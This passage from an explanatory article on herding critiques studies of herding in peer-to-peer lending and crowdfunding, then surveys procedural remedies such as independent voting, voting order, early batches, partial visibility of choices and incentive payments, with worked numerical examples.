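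Similar amounts may not mean copying either. Many lenders probably put the same small sum into each loan, since spreading money over many loans reduces risk, and the automatic plans could do the same. If several such lenders arrived together and others lending more came later, neighbouring amounts would be similar even if nobody had copied. The coefficient also misses people who decided to lend because others had, but lent their own usual amount.

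The data include only loans that reached their target, which makes the loans hard to compare. More than 98% of HR borrowers failed to reach their target, so those who succeeded were probably unusual in ways that the grade does not show.

Dambanemuya and colleagues define rational herding in terms of repayment and attribute that definition to Zhang and Liu, but Zhang and Liu use the term to describe how lenders reason.

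Riskier loans can earn more than safe ones even when some are not repaid. If someone lends $100 for a year to each of ten people at 20%, and one repays nothing, the lender earns $180 in interest and loses $100, for a gain of $80. Ten safe loans at 7% would earn $70. The riskier loans were the better choice, but if many lenders had backed the one that defaulted, it would count as an irrational herd. The regression did not control for the interest rate, so it cannot distinguish lenders who misjudged a risk from those who accepted it for a higher return.

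The clearest sign that the crowd had useful information is that loans with more contributions were more likely to be repaid, even with the borrower's credit grade, debts and amount requested held constant. Doubling the number of contributions was associated with about 20% higher odds of repayment. The number of contributions was a control variable in this analysis, which accounted for borrowers' credit more fully than Zhang and Liu's did. But lenders who each judged the borrower independently could have produced the same result.

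### Early money on crowdfunding sites

Researchers disagree even about whether early money attracts more money. Van de Rijt's team found that it did on Kickstarter, and Dambanemuya and colleagues cite several studies that agree. They also cite work by Zaggl and Block (2019) and by Koning and Model (2013) in which small early contributions reduced later ones. Chan and colleagues (2020) found a U-shaped pattern, in which later contributions were lowest after a medium amount of early funding. Individual investments on the Danish site Lendino followed a similar curve as the number of recent investors grew.

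The usual explanation for the negative effect is that a project with no money may be new, whereas a project with a few dollars has had at least one visitor who was unwilling to give much. An early contribution shows both that somebody considered the project and how much they were prepared to risk on it, so a sizeable one is encouraging but a tiny one may be worse than none. This could reconcile the studies, although it is not clear how small a contribution must be to put others off.

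The amount a project raises is a poor measure of whether people were right to support it. Dambanemuya and colleagues cite a study by Stevenson and colleagues (2019) of investors buying shares in new companies, which took the quality of the company into account. When the crowd seemed enthusiastic, novices were less likely to react to warning signs in the company's pitch, and they invested nearly three times as much in a poor venture as experts did.

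Tipaldi, Gallucci and Liñares-Zegarra (2026), in *Herding behaviour in equity crowdfunding and P2P lending markets*, combined 30 studies of whether earlier investment predicts later investment. They converted each result into a partial correlation, which measures how closely two things move together after allowing for other factors. The average was 0.04 overall, 0.07 for lending and about zero for crowdfunding in company shares. The average was also about zero in the six studies that accounted for competing offers on the site, compared with 0.05 in the other 24. Individual results varied so widely that a new study could plausibly find a negative effect.

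Even these small averages may be too high. Tipaldi and colleagues used Zhang and Liu's estimate of $377 for each extra $1,000, which does not control for fixed differences between listings, instead of the corrected $256. Zhang and Liu's partial correlation was one of the largest of the 30, and by a rough calculation the corrected figure would have halved it. The analysis also measures only whether earlier investment attracts more investment, not whether the investments turned out well.

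### Later evidence from China

Researchers have used records from two Chinese sites to study which lenders follow others. Caglayan, Talavera and Zhang (2021), in *Herding Behaviour in P2P Lending Markets*, used more than five million observations of individual investors on Renrendai from October 2010 to October 2018. They analysed only manual bids. They could also compare the same investor across many loans, which the Prosper studies did not do.

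Only experienced investors preferred loans that had attracted strong interest in the previous hours, and they did so mostly in the first hour of a session. On Prosper, loans with more herding had lenders with slightly worse records (correlation −0.04). Experience on a site also doesn't necessarily mean skill at choosing loans. Experienced investors on Renrendai, where most listings filled within five hours, may have learned that popular loans fill quickly.

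Lowry, Xiao and Yuan (2023), in *How Lending Experience and Borrower Credit Influence Rational Herding Behavior*, studied novices who followed prominent, experienced lenders on PPDai, another Chinese site. They conclude that this reduced losses from default. Following a few people with known experience is different from following a large number of lenders, many of whom may have copied one another.

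Their simulations suggest that without rational herding, the number of successful loans on PPDai would have been about 46% lower. If "successful" means that a loan reached its target, this figure measures the amount of lending, not how well lenders chose. Herding concentrates money on fewer listings, so more loans reach their targets whether or not the borrowers are reliable. PPDai also showed everyone the borrower's credit score, so some novices may have chosen the same loans as experienced lenders because both groups saw the same score.

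## Changes to procedure that make wrong herds less likely

Lenders on Prosper could see earlier bids, but not which earlier lenders had judged the borrower for themselves. Anyone who runs a committee, a website or a queue can change what people see, the order in which they choose, or what they earn for choosing well. Most of these changes are meant to make people's choices reveal more of their private evidence, but they usually leave some people with less help from others.

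### Independent answers first

The remedy with the best experimental support is to collect everyone's answer before showing anyone the others' answers. In Frey and van de Rijt's quizzes, majorities were right less often when people answered in turn. In Becker and colleagues' groups, everyone answered alone before seeing a tally, and majorities that were right at first stayed right.

The procedure takes time and requires everyone to form an opinion, including people who know little and would sensibly have relied on others. It also cannot correct a mistake that most of the group shares.

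Full independence is hard to achieve. Mann points out that peer reviewers write their reports separately but can still infer something about past reviewers' decisions from an author's status. Buyers can similarly infer something about earlier buyers' choices from a product's market share.

### Letting the least senior vote first

In the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaea, the least senior members voted first, which kept them from deferring to their elders' votes. According to *Optimizing Voting Order on Sequential Juries* (2020), the US Supreme Court also voted in this order until recently. But in some courts, judges discuss the case in order of seniority before voting in reverse order, so the junior judges already know what the senior ones think.

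The same paper proves a result that counts against the practice. Three jurors of different ability vote in turn, each for the verdict they consider more likely, and the majority decides. The verdict is right more often when they vote from ablest to least able than in the reverse order. If the ablest juror votes last, the other two may have already settled the verdict. The best order is the juror of middle ability, then the ablest, then the least able.

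The theorem assumes that signals vary in strength. If each signal is either right or wrong with a known probability, as in the two-option model, the Sanhedrin's order can do better. The table shows how often the majority is right for two juries.

| Accuracy of the three jurors | Least able first | Ablest first | Middle, ablest, least able |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 70%, 80% | 78.8% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
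| 65%, 70%, 80% | 80.7% | 80.0% | 80.7% |

If the most able juror votes first, the other two copy, and the verdict is only as accurate as that juror's signal. If the least able juror votes first, the verdict is the same as in an independent vote. An independent vote is better than having the most able juror vote first only if the two less able jurors, when they agree, are more reliable than the most able one alone.

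Committee members may also care about their reputations. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2001), in *Information aggregation in debate*, modelled experts who want to appear well informed. Some may suppress what they know and herd under any speaking order, though a well-chosen order brings out more of their information. Starting with the least expert is not always best. A committee of abler experts can make worse decisions because it herds more.

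### An early batch that chooses alone

Sgroi (2000), in *Optimizing Information in the Herd*, studied what happens if a planner forces some people to decide before they can learn from others. Their choices then reveal their private signals to everyone who decides later. Peres and colleagues call these people guinea pigs.

Suppose that signals are right 70% of the time and that people follow their own signal when the evidence is balanced. A website hides all choices from a small first batch of visitors, then shows all earlier choices to the rest, who reason as in the two-option model. The table shows the effect of different batch sizes.

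| People who choose alone | Lines that settle on the better option | Expected wrong choices, line of 100 | Expected wrong choices, line of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 16 | 156 |
| 5 | 90% | 11 | 100 |
| 15 | 97% | 7 | 37 |
| 39 | 99.7% | 12 | 15 |
| 99 | over 99.9% | 30 | 30 |

Each person in the batch is wrong 30% of the time, so a batch of 39 makes about 12 wrong choices. Those errors are worth accepting in a line of 1,000 people, but in a line of 100 the best batch size is about 15. The best size grows by roughly 24 each time the line becomes ten times longer, which fits a result Peres and colleagues cite, that the best number of guinea pigs grows with the logarithm of the number of people.

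Batching lowers accuracy only for the people in the batch. Someone near the end of a batch of 39 is right 70% of the time, but would have been right 84% of the time if they had seen the earlier choices.

A batch does harm if people's signals are misleading. Suppose each signal is right only 45% of the time because of a shared misconception, but everyone trusts it as before. The line then settles on the better option 40% of the time without a batch but only 25% of the time with a batch of 39, because a larger sample reproduces the misconception more reliably.

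The evidence for this remedy comes from models, although Sgroi suggests that firms already do something similar. He interprets promotions as an attempt to overcome herding and raise sales. He considers sellers of both worthless and valuable products.

### Hiding or delaying counts

A site could also hide everyone's choices permanently, but this would throw away useful information. *Information Cascades on Arbitrary Topologies* (Wan, Xia and colleagues, 2016) analyzes the urn game with signals that are right two-thirds of the time. A third of people guess wrong if nobody sees anyone else's guess, compared with a fifth on average if everyone sees all earlier guesses.

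Showing each person a random part of the record works much better than either. Wan and colleagues prove that if each earlier choice is visible with the right probability, the expected number of wrong choices grows only as the logarithm of the number of people, so the share of wrong choices shrinks towards zero. The right probability is inversely proportional to that logarithm, so larger crowds should see a smaller share of earlier choices.

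The method works because the first people in line see at most one earlier choice, so they follow their own signals. Later people see a growing sample of choices, most of which are right. If people see too many earlier choices, the first few can all be wrong and mislead almost everyone else, and if they see too few, many have little to go on besides their own signals. No other pattern of visibility can reduce the number of errors below this logarithmic rate, even if a planner tells some people to follow only their own signals.

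In Wan and colleagues' model, people follow the majority of what they see, counting their own signal as one vote. Real users may also learn what is popular in other ways. Mann doubts that anyone can control information about popularity tightly enough on review sites and social media.

Hiding earlier choices can make people worse off, even when seeing those choices misleads some of them. In Zhang's simulation of the kidney queue, patients benefited less overall when they knew nothing about earlier refusals. In Celis and colleagues' online courses, readers reported learning less from explanations chosen by voters who could not see the vote counts.

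### Ordering items by something other than popularity

A site that stops sorting by popularity prevents early luck from deciding which items people notice. Random order gives every item the same chance, but it shows people poor items as often as good ones. Ordering by quality avoids this, though the site first has to find out which items are good. In Abeliuk and colleagues' experiment with science stories, ordering by quality produced more consistent winners than ordering by popularity.

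Suppose 40% of viewers recommend one story and 30% recommend another. After 50 people have viewed each, the worse story has the higher recommendation rate about one time in seven. After 400 views each, this happens less than one time in 500. A site with a hundred new stories would need 40,000 views to give each one 400, and many of those views would go to stories that most people don't like.

Ranking too soon brings back the problem of early luck. A story whose only viewer recommended it has a perfect rate and would go straight to the top. A site can reduce this risk by showing new items in random positions until enough people have seen them, which is a version of the early batch.

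### Paying people to try untested options

A site can also pay people to choose options that look worse but have rarely been tried. *Incentivizing Exploration with Heterogeneous Value of Money* (Han, Kempe and Qiang, 2015) gives the example of an online shop with many similar cameras. Each buyer wants the camera that looks best from current reviews, so a new camera that may be better gets few reviews. If a buyer, going by the reviews, values one camera at $200 and the new one at $180, a discount of just over $20 on the new one is enough for them to buy it.

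Frazier, Kempe and colleagues (2014), in *Incentivizing exploration*, worked out how much such payments can achieve. They compare the total reward with what a planner would get by making every choice directly. Let *b* be the planner's spending and *ρ* the reward achieved, both as shares of that ideal total. Future rewards count for less, by a factor *γ* per person. The planner can guarantee the share *ρ*, whatever the options are like, if

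√*b* + √(1 − *ρ*) > √*γ*,

and cannot if the left side is smaller. With *γ* at 0.9, a planner who pays nothing can guarantee only 10% of the ideal total. Spending 6% of that total is enough to guarantee half of it, and spending just over 40% guarantees 90%.

These figures describe the worst case. The planner reaches them by deciding at random, for each person, whether to let them choose freely or pay them to make the choice that is best in the long run. Steele (2015), in *Incentives encourage greater exploration, research finds*, lists another application, birdwatchers who report sightings for science, because they prefer places where they expect to see many birds.

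Payments work less well when people differ in how much they value money. A professional photographer may refuse to compromise on quality for any reasonable discount. Han and colleagues also prove that payments cannot steer people to the best long-run choices if the planner sees only the outcome of each choice and not the choice itself. A funding agency, for example, may be unable to tell whether a scientist deliberately pursued an ambitious idea or stumbled on the result.

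Paying people to explore is sometimes unnecessary. In *Incentivising Exploration and Recommendations for Contextual Bandits with Payments* (2020), a platform that never paid did well on real data, but on some artificial data it consistently did worse than one that paid. A possible reason is that real customers have varied needs, so they try a variety of options anyway. *Geometry Meets Incentives* (2025) adds that payments can greatly speed up early learning in some applications, subject to legal and ethical limits.

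In all these models, people see how earlier choices turned out, so they can learn from a single trial. If they see only the choices, as in a cascade, the planner also has to make those choices informative. In *Informational Herding, Optimal Experimentation* (2021), Smith, Sørensen and Tian find that people should lean against the option that looks better, and lean harder the more certain its advantage seems. In one of their payment schemes, as Cheredina and Lukyanov describe it, each person's payment depends on whether the next person makes the same choice.

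### Letting people test the options

People who can test an option may not need to rely on the crowd. In Cheredina and Lukyanov's model, people can pay for a public test and earn a bounty if it proves that H is better.

In the main example, signals are right 75% of the time and a correct choice is worth 1. A test costs 0.7 and pays a bounty of 2 if it succeeds, which happens half the time when H is better and never when L is better. People choose H when the evidence is balanced, so without tests the crowd settles on H too easily. It is wrong 31% of the time when L is better and 8% of the time when H is better. With tests, the crowd is never wrong when L is better, but it is wrong 14% of the time when H is better. The average error falls from 19% to 7%.

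The increase comes from failed tests. If the first person has a signal for H, the public belief in H rises to 75%, but a failed test then lowers it to 60%. After that, two signals for L in a row are enough to turn the crowd to L permanently.

The next table shows the effect of the bounty when a test costs only 0.2 and signals are right two-thirds of the time.

| Bounty | Crowd wrong when H is better | Crowd wrong when L is better | Average |
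|---|---|---|---|
| No tests available | 14% | 43% | 29% |
| 0 | 22% | 11% | 17% |
| 0.25 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 0% | 6% |
| 2 | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Tests reduce the average error in every row. But a planner who mainly wants to avoid abandoning a good option would do worse with unpaid tests than with none, and slightly worse with a bounty of 0.5 than with one of 0.25. The model assumes that nobody can conceal a failed test, but in practice people who test a product and find nothing may not report it.

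### Paying for the group's accuracy

People copy partly because it helps them be right, so paying them for the group's accuracy might make them copy less. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (Bazazi, von Zimmermann and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 141 people in 23 groups of about four to eight. Each group answered 16 questions about London's geography, such as where most of the city's Korean residents live.

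Participants saw a map for five seconds and then marked their answer by moving a dot on a phone or tablet. They saw the map again and gave a second answer. On half of the questions, the second map also showed a star at the average position of the group's first answers. Nobody saw anyone else's individual answer.

Under individual payment, participants earned an entry into a prize draw when their own second answer was in the correct square of a twelve-square grid. Under group payment, they earned one when the group's answer was accurate. Bazazi and colleagues measured diversity by how far participants' second answers were from the average first answer, and group error by how far the average second answer was from the truth. The table gives the estimated probability that showing the star had each effect.

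| Payment for | Star reduced diversity | Star increased group error |
|---|---|---|
| Own accuracy | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Group's accuracy | 73% | 69% |

When people were rewarded for their own accuracy, their answers moved towards the star, and the group's average answer became less accurate. When they were rewarded for the group's accuracy, there was little evidence that the star changed either measure. Rewarding group accuracy therefore preserved diversity and accuracy, although according to the paper's abstract, it increased both.

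Strong evidence of an effect under one payment scheme and weak evidence under the other does not show that the two effects differ. Averaged over questions with and without the star, there was no strong evidence that payment affected diversity (76%) or error (65%). It is also unclear whether each group experienced both payment schemes, because the paper describes four blocks of questions covering every combination but also splits the participants into 70 under one scheme and 71 under the other.

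Moving towards an average does not by itself change the average, so something else must have caused the extra error. People on the correct side of the average may have moved further than those on the wrong side, or a second look at the map may have helped people more when no star distracted them.

Other experiments on group payment had mixed results. Hung and Plott also found less copying in the urn game when they paid everyone when the majority was correct. But in Frey and van de Rijt's online quiz, people followed the tally more when part of their pay depended on the group.

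Mann expects group payment to work only in small, stable groups, because one person's vote rarely changes the result in a large group. If each person is right two-thirds of the time and votes independently, any one person's vote decides the majority about 4% of the time in a group of 25, and about 0.02% of the time in a group of 101. People in a large group therefore get almost no feedback on whether their own vote was useful, and have little reason to put effort into it.

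### Paying more for correct choices that few others have made

Mann instead proposes paying individuals for being right, but paying less for an option the more people have already chosen it. He proves that the right reduction makes rational people choose independently even though they can see every earlier choice. If one person alone is right with probability *p*, the reward for choosing an option should be divided by *p*/(1 − *p*) once for each person who has already chosen it.

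With *p* at two-thirds, each earlier choice of an option halves the reward for choosing it correctly. Suppose three people have chosen A and one has chosen B. If they chose independently, the odds are 4 to 1 that A is correct. But a correct choice of A now earns one-eighth of the original reward, while a correct choice of B earns half. This fourfold difference exactly cancels the evidence for A, so the next person does best to follow their own signal.

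In a group of 25, the majority is then right about 96% of the time, as in Condorcet's theorem. With *p* at two-thirds, the total payout can never exceed twice the first person's reward, however large the group is.

Competition strong enough to cancel all the social information makes individuals right less often, because they no longer benefit from what others know. Mann's calculations show that collective accuracy is highest at that level of competition, while individual accuracy is highest with only slight competition. A site designed to help each user choose well should therefore use much weaker competition than one designed to produce a reliable majority.

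The organiser also needs to know roughly how hard the question is. Mann finds that competition somewhat stronger than the ideal does less harm than competition that is too weak, especially in large groups, but very strong competition makes the majority less accurate than no competition. Rewarding people for agreeing with earlier choices always lowers collective accuracy in his model. The organiser has little room for error when people are barely better than chance, which is also when wrong majorities lasted in the quiz experiments.

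The rewards soon become tiny. With *p* at two-thirds, the thirteenth person to choose an option can earn only 1/4,096 of what the first could. Mann suggests this might encourage people with strong evidence to go first and others to move on to different questions. But people who have to answer late would have little reason to think carefully.

These results are proofs and calculations that assume people understand the rewards and respond rationally, and Mann says experiments must test whether real people do. The scheme also works only if somebody eventually learns which option was correct. Political pundits, for example, can build a reputation on unusual opinions without making predictions that anyone can check, and a reputation gained this way encourages people to be different whether or not they are right.
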